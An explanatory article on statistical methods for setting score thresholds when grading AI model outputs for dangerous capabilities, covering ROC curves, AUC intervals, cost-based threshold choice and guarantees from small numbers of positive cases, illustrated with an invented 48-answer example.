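# Estimating Detection Thresholds for Dangerous AI Capabilities from Small Samples of Graded Scores

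## Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

AI developers and outside bodies, such as government institutes, test large AI models for dangerous capabilities. These are abilities that could contribute to serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a protected network. In many of these tests, a human expert, a program or a second AI model grades the model's output on an ordered scale, say from 0 (useless) to 10 (complete and correct). The decision that follows is yes or no, such as whether to send an answer to a reviewer or whether to add safeguards before releasing a model, so someone has to choose the score at which to act.

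Other fields have faced this problem for decades. The psychologist John Swets (1992) wrote in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics* that a threshold converts graded evidence into a positive or negative decision. In *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) found such problems in health care, public safety, manufacturing and the military. Swets and colleagues argued in a companion article for general readers that the decision process is essentially the same in all of these fields. The standard tool is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and its mathematics is not specific to medicine.

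A hospital can collect data from hundreds of patients in whom a biopsy later confirmed or ruled out the disease, but an evaluator of dangerous capabilities may have only a handful of confirmed dangerous cases, or none. The evaluator's scores also tend to cluster at the bottom of the scale.

### Outputs, models and two kinds of threshold

A positive case is one that truly has the dangerous property, and a negative case is one that lacks it. What counts as a case depends on what the evaluator wants to flag. If the evaluator wants to flag single outputs, each answer is a case, so one model can supply thousands, and experts can check a sample of them. If the evaluator wants to flag whole models, each model is only one case, however many answers it gives, and its score might be an average over an entire test. A threshold for answers can't be applied directly to models, because someone must still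 decide how many flagged answers make a model dangerous.

The word "threshold" also has two meanings here. A capability threshold is a level of ability that a developer's policy describes in words and that triggers safeguards when reached, such as being able to give a person with basic scientific training real help in making a known biological weapon. A score threshold (a "cutoff" in medical papers) is a number on the grading scale, and every case at or above it gets flagged. The capability threshold determines which cases are positive, so rewriting it can turn some negatives into positives and change the whole ROC curve. An evaluator who moves the score threshold changes only which cases are flagged, which gives another point on the same curve.

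All of this requires a reference standard, which is a procedure for finding out which cases really are positive. For a patient it might be a biopsy, and for a model's answer it might be the verdict of specialists who check it line by line. According to the medical physicist Charles Metz, in *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation* (1979), the standard need not be perfect, but it has to be considerably more reliable than the test under study and independent of the information that the test provides. A grader's marks therefore can't be the reference standard for testing that same grader.

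### From a table of scores to a curve

The usual account is that the ROC curve dates from the Second World War, when it was used to measure how well radar operators told enemy aircraft from flocks of birds (Inácio, Rodríguez-Álvarez and Gayoso-Diz, 2020, *Statistical Evaluation of Medical Tests*). *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) dates it slightly later. It says that wartime researchers looked at how each error rate varied with the threshold, and that only post-war radar research plotted the two rates against each other. Psychologists later adopted the plot, followed by radiologists. In *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, Gneiting and Vogel (2018) counted nearly 8,000 papers using it in 2017, compared with fewer than 50 a year up to 1990.

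Suppose a panel of specialists judged 8 of 48 answers from AI models to be dangerous and the other 40 not. A grader who did not know the panel's verdicts scored every answer from 0 to 10. The dangerous answers scored 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 9. Nearly half of the others scored 0, but one scored 8.

| Score | Negatives with this score | Positives with this score | Sensitivity with the threshold here | False-positive rate with the threshold here | Youden index |
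|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 0 | 8/8 = 1.000 | 40/40 = 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 8/8 = 1.000 | 22/40 = 0.550 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 8/8 = 1.000 | 14/40 = 0.350 | 0.650 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 7/8 = 0.875 | 9/40 = 0.225 | 0.650 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 7/8 = 0.875 | 5/40 = 0.125 | 0.750 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 6/8 = 0.750 | 3/40 = 0.075 | 0.675 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 5/8 = 0.625 | 2/40 = 0.050 | 0.575 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 4/8 = 0.500 | 1/40 = 0.025 | 0.475 |
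| 8 | 1 | 1 | 3/8 = 0.375 | 1/40 = 0.025 | 0.350 |
| 9 | 0 | 2 | 2/8 = 0.250 | 0/40 = 0.000 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0/8 = 0.000 | 0/40 = 0.000 | 0.000 |

Sensitivity, or the true-positive rate, is the share of positive cases that score at or above the threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of negative cases that do so, and specificity is one minus that rate. In symbols, for a threshold c:

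sensitivity(c) = P(score ≥ c | positive)

false-positive rate(c) = P(score ≥ c | negative)

A threshold of 4 flags seven of the eight positives and five of the forty negatives. Lowering the threshold can only raise the true and false positive rates or leave them unchanged.

The ROC curve plots sensitivity (vertical axis) against the false-positive rate (horizontal axis) as the threshold moves. In this data set, a threshold of 10 flags nothing and gives the bottom left corner, while a threshold of 0 flags everything and gives the top right. According to Metz, the name comes from the idea that the receiver of the test's information can operate at any point on the curve by choosing a suitable threshold. He also showed how to get a curve from coarse human ratings. A radiologist sorts images into five grades of confidence, and the analyst counts only the top grade as positive, then the top two,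 and so on. N grades yield N − 1 points between the corners. The table uses the same method with the ten grades that occur in it, which yields nine points.

If the scores carried no information, the curve would run along the diagonal, where positives and negatives are equally likely to be flagged. If they separated positives from negatives perfectly, it would pass through the top left corner. The curve depends only on the order of the scores, so it would be identical if the grader used 0, 1, 10, 100 and so on instead of 0, 1, 2, 3. This is convenient for graded scores because we don't have to assume that the distance from 3 to 4 equals the distance from 8 to 9.

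### The area under the curve, and what ties do to it

The most common summary of the whole curve is the area under it (AUC). It equals the chance that a randomly drawn positive outscores a randomly drawn negative, with ties counting half. Metz, Starr and Lusted (1976), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Detection Performance in Medicine*, describe this as a forced choice. An observer sees two images, only one of which contains a lesion, and the AUC is the fraction of such pairs in which the observer correctly picks the image with the lesion.

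The 8 positives and 40 negatives form 320 pairs. The positive that scored 2 outscores the 26 negatives at 0 and 1 and ties with the five at 2, which gives 28.5 when each tie counts as half. The positive at 4 outscores 35 and ties with two, for 36. Those at 5, 6, 7 and 8 contribute 37.5, 38.5, 39 and 39.5, and the two at 9 each outscore all 40 negatives. The total is 299, so the AUC is 299/320 = 0.934. Gneiting and Vogel proposed a scale of adjectives for AUC values, on which 0.85 to 0.95 is "strong".

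Ten of the 320 pairs are ties, and software does not always treat them correctly. *An overview of methods for receiver operating characteristic analysis* (Dowd, Blette and colleagues, 2024) describes the empirical curve for data without ties as a staircase, with one step up for each positive and one step across for each negative. The tutorial's sample code sorts the cases and steps through them one at a time, without grouping equal scores. On tied data, the path would then depend on the order of the cases in the file, and the area for these 48 answers could be anywhere from 294/320 = 0.919 to 304/320 = 0.950. Computing one point per distinct score, as the table does, and joining the points with straight lines avoids this problem. Gneiting and Vogel justify the straight lines by noting that a point on one is what an evaluator would get by choosing at random between the thresholds at its two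 ends. For instance, tossing a coin to classify each answer that scored exactly 4 would give, on average, the point halfway between those for thresholds 4 and 5.

The slope of each piece of the curve has a meaning too. It is the share of positives with a given score divided by the share of negatives with that score, in other words how strongly that particular score points to danger. It ought to fall steadily as one moves up and to the right, because a high score should be worse news than a low one. Here it doesn't. No positive scored 3 and one scored 2, so on these data a 2 is more alarming than a 3, which is surely an accident of having eight positives. Gneiting and Vogel insist on this point, since flagging everything above a threshold makes sense only if the probability of a positive rises with the score. Their repair is to pool neighbouring scores that are out of order, which amounts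 to stretching a string over the top of the curve. The thresholds 3 and 8 fall below the string. Both are plainly bad choices, since 4 flags as many positives as 3 with fewer false alarms, and 7 catches one positive more than 8 at the same false-positive rate. (The other common repair is to assume a smooth shape such as the binormal model, a two-parameter curve that arises when some rising transformation makes both groups' scores normal.)

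### What a flag means when positives are rare

Sensitivity and the false-positive rate each look at one group only, so neither depends on how common positives are. Hence an evaluator can build an ROC curve from a sample with far more positives than the world contains. In the invented data one answer in six is positive, and with the threshold at 4, seven of the twelve flagged answers (58%) really are dangerous. But the evaluator chose that mix. The share of flagged cases that are positive, which medical statisticians call the positive predictive value, depends on the prevalence of positives in the population where the threshold will operate. The formula in Inácio and colleagues is

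positive predictive value = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

Suppose that 1% of answers in actual use are dangerous. Among 10,000 answers, 100 are then positive and 9,900 are negative. A threshold of 4 flags about 88 of the positives and about 1,238 of the negatives, so only about 6.6% of the flagged answers are positive. With the same grader, threshold and AUC of 0.934, the figure would be 44% at a prevalence of 10% and 0.7% at a prevalence of 0.1%.

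A flag raises the probability of danger from 1 in 100 to 1 in 15, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 1 in 700. Whether that is good enough depends on what happens to flagged cases. Fourteen false alarms for every dangerous answer found may be quite acceptable if a specialist spends five minutes on each case, but probably not if a flag delays the release of a model by months.

Overall accuracy, the share of all cases that the evaluator gets right, is not useful here because it can be high even when the evaluator detects nothing. Metz pointed out that a physician who calls every patient healthy is right 95% of the time when 5% are ill. In the invented example, sensitivity and specificity at a threshold of 4 are both 0.875, so accuracy is 87.5% at any prevalence. But flagging nothing would be 99% accurate if 1% of answers were dangerous.

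The ROC curve is independent of prevalence only if the kinds of positives and negatives stay the same. Metz noted that if early disease is harder to detect than advanced disease, the curve depends on the mix of the two among the patients studied. Similarly, the eight dangerous answers might be flagrant ones that specialists wrote for the test, while dangerous answers in real use might be subtler. In that case, 7/8 is the sensitivity for the wrong population, and adjusting for prevalence won't correct it.

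Prevalence is harder to interpret for whole models, because there is no large population of models from which the next one is a random draw. The formula instead uses the evaluator's own probability, before seeing the score, that the model has the capability. People will disagree about this probability, and therefore about the predictive value.

### Choosing the threshold

The curve lists the available compromises without picking one. Its area doesn't pick one either. Three rules for doing so are in common use.

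The rule that needs the least information is to maximise the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, or equivalently sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. On the plot it is the height of the curve above the diagonal. In the invented data it peaks at a threshold of 4, where it is 0.875 − 0.125 = 0.75. Inácio and colleagues count it as a merit that the index, unlike the AUC, supplies a threshold. The formula includes neither prevalence nor the relative weight of the two errors, but Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, showed that using it implicitly lets the prevalence set that weight. At a prevalence of 1%, one miss counts as much as 99 false alarms, and at 10% it counts as much as 9. Because these ratios depend only on prevalence, they would match what decision-makers want only by coincidence, and Smits doubted that they do.

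An evaluator can instead cap one error rate and minimise the other. *Finding the Optimal Threshold of a Parametric ROC Curve* (Hwang, Hung and colleagues, 2018) describes two versions of this rule. One requires a minimum sensitivity and maximises specificity, and the other does the reverse. In the invented data, capping the false-positive rate at 5%, perhaps because reviewers can read no more than that, gives a threshold of 6 and a sensitivity of 5/8. Requiring a sensitivity of at least 85% gives a threshold of 4. The rule is easy to explain and audit, but with few positives, a small change in the requirement can move the threshold a lot. Each of the eight positives accounts for 12.5 percentage points of sensitivity, so raising the requirement from 85% to 90% lowers the threshold from 4 to 2 and raises the false-positive rate from 12.5% to 35%.

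The remaining rule puts the costs in openly. Metz (1978), in *Basic Principles of ROC Analysis*, used the average cost of a diagnosis to find the best compromise between errors. In a simplified form, the expected cost per case is

prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) × cost of a miss + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate × cost of a false alarm

Here the cost of a miss means how much worse it is to overlook a positive than to catch it, and the cost of a false alarm means how much worse it is to flag a negative than to leave it alone. Lowering the threshold is worth while as long as the gain in sensitivity, weighted by prevalence and the cost of a miss, exceeds the added false positives with their own weights. On a smooth curve the best point is therefore where the slope equals

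((1 − prevalence) / prevalence) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

A worked example from the National Academies considers screening for a disease with a prevalence of 10%, where a false positive shortens life by 0.05 years and the corresponding figure for a true case is 0.5 years. The slope is (0.9 × 0.05)/(0.1 × 0.5) = 0.90, which falls near the middle of most ROC curves and corresponds to a sensitivity of 80% on the curve in the example.

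For dangerous capabilities, the two factors in the formula push the threshold strongly in opposite directions. Metz advised keeping the false-positive rate small when the disease is rare, and accepting a higher one when finding the positives matters most. A dangerous capability may well be both rare and serious. At a prevalence of 1% the first factor is 99, and the choice of threshold then depends on how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. The following table gives the expected loss for 1,000 cases, ten of them positive, measured in false alarms.

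| Score threshold | Expected misses | Expected false alarms | Total if a miss costs 100 false alarms | Total if a miss costs 1,000 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 346.5 | 347 | 347 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 222.75 | 348 | 1,473 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 123.75 | 249 | 1,374 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 74.25 | 324 | 2,574 |
| 9 | 7.5 | 0 | 750 | 7,500 |

If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the target slope is 0.99 and the threshold stays at 4, as expected, since the Youden rule in effect treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the target slope drops to 0.099 and the best threshold is 2, which misses no dangerous answers but flags more than a third of the harmless ones. If the two errors are equally bad, the best threshold is 9, which misses three-quarters of the dangerous answers.

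On a jagged curve, applying the slope formula one grade at a time can end the search too early. Lowering the threshold from 4 to 3 gains no sensitivity, so someone using this method would stay at 4 even if a miss were as bad as 1,000 false alarms. The relevant slope is that of the direct step from 4 to 2, along the curve's convex hull, which is 0.125/0.225 = 0.56. Calculating the weighted total of misses and false alarms at every threshold, as in the table, avoids this error.

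Hardly anyone in medicine uses the cost rule. Hwang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of obtaining the costs, and Bradley, writing about machine-learning classifiers, also remarked that the costs of individual errors are rarely known. They are even harder to obtain for a weapon that nobody has built. Scurich (2022), working on aviation security, called the acceptable trade-off between the two errors an inherently subjective value judgement. That seems right, and it means that no amount of data on scores can settle the trade-off. The other rules involve the same judgement but leave it unstated, and under the Youden index the prevalence determines the trade-off.

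A rough estimate of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm can be enough to choose a threshold. At a prevalence of 1%, a threshold of 4 is the best choice if a miss is between about 40 and 178 times as bad as a false alarm, so two people whose estimates differ by a factor of four may still agree on the threshold. The prevalence matters just as much, however. If it is 0.1%, the same threshold is best only if a miss is between about 400 and 1,800 times as bad. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) drew the general conclusion for scientific inference that nobody can choose a threshold by weighing the consequences of error without considering base rates.

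The invented data have another weakness, whichever rule is used to choose the threshold. The only reason to lower the threshold from 4 to 2 is a single dangerous answer that scored 2. If the grader had given that answer a 4, sensitivity at a threshold of 4 would have been 8/8, and there would have been no reason to go lower, however harmful a miss might be.

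## What a handful of positive cases can establish

In the invented data, a single dangerous answer that scored 2 could move the threshold because there were only eight dangerous answers. We can use sampling theory to work out how much eight positives and 40 negatives can establish, mostly without assuming anything about the shape of the score distribution. We do have to assume that the cases are independent draws from the population in which the threshold will be used.

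### Sensitivity and the false-positive rate

Each of the eight positives accounts for 12.5 percentage points of sensitivity, and each of the 40 negatives accounts for 2.5 points of the false-positive rate. An evaluator who wants a false-positive rate of 1% will observe either zero or at least 2.5%, and neither result shows whether the true rate is 1%.

At a threshold of 4 the observed sensitivity was 7/8. A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The exact version, known as the Clopper-Pearson interval, comes straight from the binomial distribution. Its lower limit is the sensitivity at which a grader would catch seven or more positives out of eight only 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the sensitivity at which a grader would catch seven or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Writing s for the true sensitivity,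 the two equations are

8s⁷(1 − s) + s⁸ = 0.025, which gives s = 0.473

1 − s⁸ = 0.025, which gives s = 0.997

So the grader might miss more than half of all dangerous answers or almost none of them. For the false-positive rate, 5/40, the exact interval runs from 4.2% to 26.8%, a range that matters a good deal when positives are rare. At a prevalence of 1%, the point estimates gave a 6.6% share of flagged answers that are really dangerous. Even if the sensitivity is exactly 7/8, that share falls from 17% to 3% as the false-positive rate rises from the bottom of its interval to the top.

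Many evaluators use a simpler interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent observations is roughly normally distributed, but here there are only eight positive cases. The following table compares five kinds of 95% interval for the observed result and for a sample in which the grader catches all eight.

| Method | Interval for 7 of 8 | Interval for 8 of 8 |
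|---|---|---|
| Normal theory | 65% to 110% | 100% to 100% |
| Bootstrap percentiles | 62.5% to 100% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson score | 53% to 98% | 68% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 52% to 97% | 66% to 99.7% |
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | 47% to 99.7% | 63% to 100% |

The normal-theory interval includes impossible values in one column and has no width in the other. The bootstrap draws new samples of eight, with replacement, from the eight observed cases and takes the middle 95% of the results. If the grader caught all eight, every resample also shows 100%, so the bootstrap interval has no width either. The Wilson interval uses a normal approximation too, but computes the standard error from each candidate value of the true sensitivity instead of from the observed sensitivity. The Bayesian interval starts from a prior that treats all sensitivities as equally likely and updates it on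 the data.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods on simulated evaluations of language models. They drew 100 true success rates from a uniform distribution and generated 200 data sets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They then measured coverage, which is how often an interval contains the true rate. The 95% normal-theory intervals had only 92.5% coverage with 100 questions, and less with fewer. The bootstrap also fell short, even with 10,000 resamples each time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their nominal coverage at every size, while the exact interval was wider than necessary. On a real 20-question test of tool use, some normal-theory error bars ran past 100% or shrank to zero width, as the table shows.

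The Bayesian method may have had an unfair advantage, since its uniform prior matched the distribution of the true rates. Bowyer and colleagues reran the experiment with other distributions and with fixed true rates. With mismatched priors, the Bayesian intervals tended to be too wide in small samples, which is the safer error, and the problem faded as the data grew. Averaging over all success rates also hides how badly the normal-theory interval performs near 100%, where one hopes a grader's sensitivity will be. If the true sensitivity is 90%, the grader will catch all eight positives in 43% of samples of that size, and the interval will then have zero width and miss the true value. The interval also misses in the rare samples where the grader catches four or fewer, so the nominal 95% interval covers the true value only about 56% of the time.

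For a score threshold fixed in advance, the Wilson or exact interval is therefore a sensible choice, and the exact one is preferable if understating the uncertainty would be a serious mistake. If the evaluator instead fixes the false-positive rate, say at 5%, and estimates the sensitivity there, the threshold itself depends on the sample. In the invented data it is 6, but another 40 harmless answers could put it at 5 or 7. Dowd and colleagues warn that a Wilson interval for the sensitivity treats this threshold as known, and so leaves out the sampling error in the negatives. They recommend resampling the positives and negatives separately and finding the threshold again each time. This accounts for the missing error, but small samples remain a problem. According to *A smooth ROC curve estimator based on log-concave density estimates* (2011), Zhou and Qin found that a bootstrap interval of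 this general kind performed poorly in small samples when the sensitivity was 95% or more.

### The area under the curve

The AUC draws on all 320 pairs of positives and negatives, so one might hope that it is much more precise. It isn't, because the pairs overlap: each positive appears in 40 of them, and a positive with an unusually low score spoils many at once. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave a formula for the standard error that takes this into account. With A for the area, m for the number of positives and n for the number of negatives,

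SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn)

Q₁ is the chance that two random positives both outscore one random negative, and Q₂ is the chance that one random positive outscores two random negatives. In their example, a reader rated 109 brain scans, 51 of them abnormal, on a five-point scale. The area under the ROC curve was 0.893, with a standard error of 0.032.

There are two ways to get Q₁ and Q₂. The quick way uses only the area and assumes the scores are exponentially distributed, which gives Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). For the invented data, with A = 0.934, these are 0.877 and 0.903, and the standard error is 0.062. The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors either side runs from 0.81 to 1.06, although no area can exceed 1. The slower way counts Q₁ and Q₂ directly from the scores, which gives 0.892 and 0.881 and a standard error of 0.040. The first standard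 error is about half again as large as the second, and eight positives are too few to show which standard error is nearer the truth.

Collecting more harmless answers would reduce the standard error only slightly, because most of it comes from having just eight dangerous answers. With unlimited harmless answers and the same eight dangerous ones, the standard error would fall from 0.062 to 0.061 by the quick method, and from 0.040 to about 0.034 by direct counting.

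Most ROC software offers the DeLong method. For each positive, it computes the share of negatives that score lower, and for each negative, the share of positives that score higher. The variance of the AUC is the variance of the first set of shares divided by the number of positives, plus the variance of the second set divided by the number of negatives. On the invented data, the standard error is again 0.040, and the interval is 0.86 to 1.01. The one dangerous answer that scored 2 accounts for about 54% of the AUC's variance. Without that answer, the AUC would have been higher and the interval narrower.

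Computing the interval on the logit scale, log(A/(1 − A)), and converting the limits back keeps it inside the possible range. With the DeLong standard error this gives 0.80 to 0.98, which extends further below the estimate than above it, as it should. *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve (AUC)* (Kottas, Kuss and Zapf, 2014) compared this approach with others on simulated data. With 40 cases in total and a true area of 0.9, the untransformed interval contained the true area 89% of the time, whereas the logit interval was slightly cautious, with coverage of up to 96% in small samples. The logit interval's coverage was slightly too low when one group was nine times the size of the other. Collapsing the scores into five grades hardly changed its median coverage but made coverage vary more across settings. *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic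 studies* (2022) also found coverage close to 95% for the DeLong variance on the logit scale, with total samples as small as 63. For sensitivities, *ssROC* (2023), a study of algorithms that identify patients with a given condition, likewise recommends logit intervals.

These methods fail when the area is exactly 1, meaning every positive in the sample outscores every negative. The DeLong variance is then zero because all the shares equal 1, the logit of 1 is infinite, and every bootstrap resample separates the groups perfectly. In *A Wild Bootstrap approach for the selection of biomarkers*, this happened with 26 patients and 41 controls. The analysts replaced the highest control value with the lowest patient value, which lowered the area to 0.9999 and let the software produce an interval. They called this conservative, which it is compared with reporting no uncertainty, but the interval's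 width depends on a control value that was substituted rather than measured.

Perfect separation can easily occur by chance with so few positives. If the grader mistakes one in ten dangerous answers for harmless ones, a sample of eight dangerous answers will include no such mistakes 43% of the time. For single proportions, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) tries adding one or two imaginary successes and the same number of imaginary failures before bootstrapping, which gives the interval some width even when the observed proportion is 100%.

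In a Bayesian analysis of the AUC, the analyst similarly puts a prior on the share of positives, and of negatives, at each grade, and updates both on the data. The interval never shrinks to a single point, but with eight positives the prior strongly influences the result. On a scale with eleven grades, the common uniform prior is equivalent to adding one imaginary case per grade to each group, so the analysis includes eleven imaginary positives and only eight real ones. For the invented data, this prior lowers the average estimate of the AUC from 0.934 to 0.80. A weaker prior, with a total weight of one imaginary case in each group, gives 0.91. An evaluator who reports a Bayesian interval from such a small sample should therefore say which prior was used and how much a different one would change the interval.

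### How easily the chosen threshold moves

A threshold picked from the data is less stable than the AUC. Suppose the grader lowers the score of one dangerous answer from 4 to 3. The AUC barely changes, from 0.934 to 0.925. But the Youden index at a threshold of 4 drops from 0.75 to 0.625, so the best threshold is now 5, where the index is 0.675. This one-point change lowers the observed sensitivity at the chosen threshold from 7/8 to 6/8 and the expected number of false alarms in 10,000 answers at 1% prevalence from about 1,238 to about 743.

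The bootstrap shows the same fragility without any regrading. A resample of the eight positives leaves out that answer 34% of the time. When it does, a threshold of 4 catches no more positives than a threshold of 5 and has at least as many false alarms, so the data give no reason to prefer 4, the threshold that the full sample selects.

Changing the selection rule doesn't fix this. Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki (2024), in *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, review ten rules, including one that picks the point on the curve closest to the top left corner. On the original marks, this rule and the Youden index both select a threshold of 4. After one mark is regraded, it selects 3 and the Youden index selects 5. Another rule in the review maximises the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a flag among positives divided by the odds of a flag among negatives.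 In the invented data, this ratio is infinite at both 2, where the grader misses no positives, and 9, where there are no false alarms.

Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki note that the typical practice for tests meant to rule out cancer is to fix a high sensitivity in advance, such as 99%. Eight positive cases are too few to verify a sensitivity of 99%, but we can calculate what sensitivity they can verify.

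### A guarantee that holds for any distribution of scores

Suppose the evaluator decides, before seeing any scores, to set the threshold at the lowest score among n positives. This threshold cannot miss any of them. Its true miss rate matters more, which is the share of all dangerous answers, including those outside the sample, that would score below it.

Let x be a miss rate that the evaluator would find unacceptable, and let q be the score that cuts off the lowest-scoring share x of all dangerous answers. The true miss rate can exceed x only if the threshold is above q. Since the threshold is the lowest score in the sample, all n positives must then have scored above q. Each does so with probability 1 − x, and they are independent, hence

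P(true miss rate > x) ≤ (1 − x)ⁿ

The two sides are equal when no scores are tied. Ties can only make the left side smaller, as long as the evaluator flags cases at the threshold as well as above it. The argument holds whether the scores are normal, skewed or bunched at the bottom.

With eight positives, (1 − x)⁸ equals 0.05 when x = 0.312, so the evaluator can be 95% confident that the miss rate is no more than 31%. In the invented data the lowest positive scored 2, and a threshold low enough to flag that answer also flags 35% of the harmless answers in the sample. Lowering the bound to 5% requires at least 59 positives, the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

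| Bound on the miss rate | Positives needed for 90% confidence | Positives needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 31.2% | 7 | 8 |
| 10% | 22 | 29 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |

No method can improve on these numbers without adding assumptions. If 5% of dangerous answers score zero, a sample of eight has a 66% chance of containing none of them, and its scores would then give no evidence that such answers exist. Only a threshold of zero would catch them, and it would flag every answer.

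With more positives, the evaluator can use a threshold that misses some of them. If the threshold is the second-lowest score, the calculation is similar but also counts the samples in which exactly one positive falls below q. Bounding the miss rate at 5% with 95% confidence then requires 93 positives. With eight positives, the second-lowest score is 4, the same threshold that the Youden index selects, and the bound on its miss rate is 47%. This bound holds only if the evaluator commits to the second-lowest score beforehand. Choosing the threshold after comparing all the candidates adds optimism, the overstatement of accuracy that comes from choosing and testing a threshold on the same data.

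Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, built this reasoning into a general procedure. It starts from the familiar rule of capping one error rate and minimising the other, which statisticians call the Neyman-Pearson approach after two founders of the theory of statistical tests. The ceiling goes on the more serious error. Their "umbrella algorithm", so called because it works with any scoring method, has the following steps:

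1. Set aside some cases of the class whose misclassification is more serious, which here means the dangerous answers. Use the remaining data to train the scoring method.
2. Score the cases that were set aside and sort them.
3. For each position in the sorted list, calculate the probability that a threshold there would break the ceiling, using the binomial sum of which (1 − x)ⁿ is the extreme case.
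4. Among the positions where this probability is within the tolerance, take the one that gives the fewest errors of the other kind.

If even the extreme position is outside the tolerance, the algorithm cannot set a threshold. Tong and colleagues give the minimum of 59 cases for a 5% ceiling and a 5% tolerance. (They also quote 45 and 29 for two other settings but swap them; the table above follows their formula.) If the grader was not trained on the positives, an evaluator can skip the split and use all of them to set the threshold. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, use the same algorithm with looser defaults of 10% and 10%, for which 22 cases suffice. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) handles smaller samples by assuming a parametric model for the scores, at the risk that the model is wrong.

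Tong and colleagues also tested the usual alternative, picking the threshold whose observed error is just within the ceiling. They generated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 cases each from two normal distributions and set a ceiling of 5%. Only about half of the resulting thresholds had a true error below 5%. Choosing the threshold by five-fold cross-validation, which averages the error over five parts of the data, did no better. The umbrella algorithm met the ceiling in at least 95% of the data sets, as designed, but made more errors of the other kind.

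The obvious method fails because it sets the threshold so that the estimated error is right at the limit, which leaves the true error about as likely to be above the limit as below it. Small samples did not cause this failure, since each data set had around 500 cases of the controlled class.

### Repeated samples are not new positive cases

The guarantee from 59 dangerous answers holds only if the answers are independent, because it comes from multiplying 1 − x by itself once per case. An evaluator who has found one prompt that elicits dangerous instructions can run it 59 times in a few minutes, but the answers may all be variations on one recipe. If the grader detects that recipe, it will give all 59 a high score. The evaluator will then have learned a lot about how the grader scores one kind of dangerous answer, but nothing about the kinds it overlooks.

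Statisticians call such data clustered. If every cluster has k answers and two answers in the same cluster have a correlation of r, then the number of independent cases that would estimate the sensitivity equally well is roughly

total number of answers / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If eight prompts have eight dangerous answers each, and answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 64 answers give about as much information as 14 independent ones. Running each prompt a thousand times would raise this only to about 16, whereas adding eight more prompts with eight answers each would double it to about 28.

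Bowyer and colleagues also simulated clustered questions, where the success rate varied by task. The normal-theory interval and the standard correction for clustering both failed in small samples because they rely on the central limit theorem. The Wilson and exact intervals assume independence, so they don't apply. Only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each task had the right coverage at every sample size, and fitting it requires a record of which answer belongs to which task. Tong and colleagues list the assumption of independence among the limitations of their algorithm and leave dependent data to future work.

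If the evaluator wants to flag whole models, each positive case is a model that truly has the dangerous capability, and a thousand answers from that model still count as one case. Versions of the same model with slightly different training may not count as separate cases either, because they tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. A grader's record on one of them is therefore weak evidence of how the grader will perform on an unrelated model.

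### When the true value is close to the threshold

Repeated samples do help measure a single model's score more precisely. Suppose the threshold is fixed, and a model counts as dangerous if its average mark on a test is at least 5. That average varies from one set of tasks to the next, so the decision can change too.

Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, analysed this problem in manufacturing, where a buyer approves a supplier if an index of production quality reaches a fixed value, often 1.33. The index typically comes from 20 to 50 measured parts. They showed that for a sample of size n

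P(index at or above the threshold) ≈ Φ(√n × (true value − threshold) / σ)

where σ measures how much the estimate varies and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the true value equals the threshold, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, whatever the sample size. More data only narrow the zone around the threshold in which the outcome is close to a coin toss, and its width shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many measurements. In data on 880 manufactured dimensions, Jiang and Yang found that values near the threshold were common.

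The same formula holds approximately for an average mark. If a model's marks have a standard deviation of 3 and its true average is 5.5, half a point above the threshold, the evaluator would flag it about 70% of the time with 10 independent tasks, 85% with 40 and 98% with 160. The evaluator would flag a model with a true average of exactly 5 half the time in all three cases.

Chance can decide whether a model right at the threshold is flagged. How much this matters depends on how the evaluator chose the threshold. If the threshold correctly balances the harm of missing a dangerous model against the harm of flagging a safe one, the two decisions are about equally good at that point, and it makes little difference which one results. If the threshold is a convention, or was estimated from eight positives, one decision may be much better than the other.

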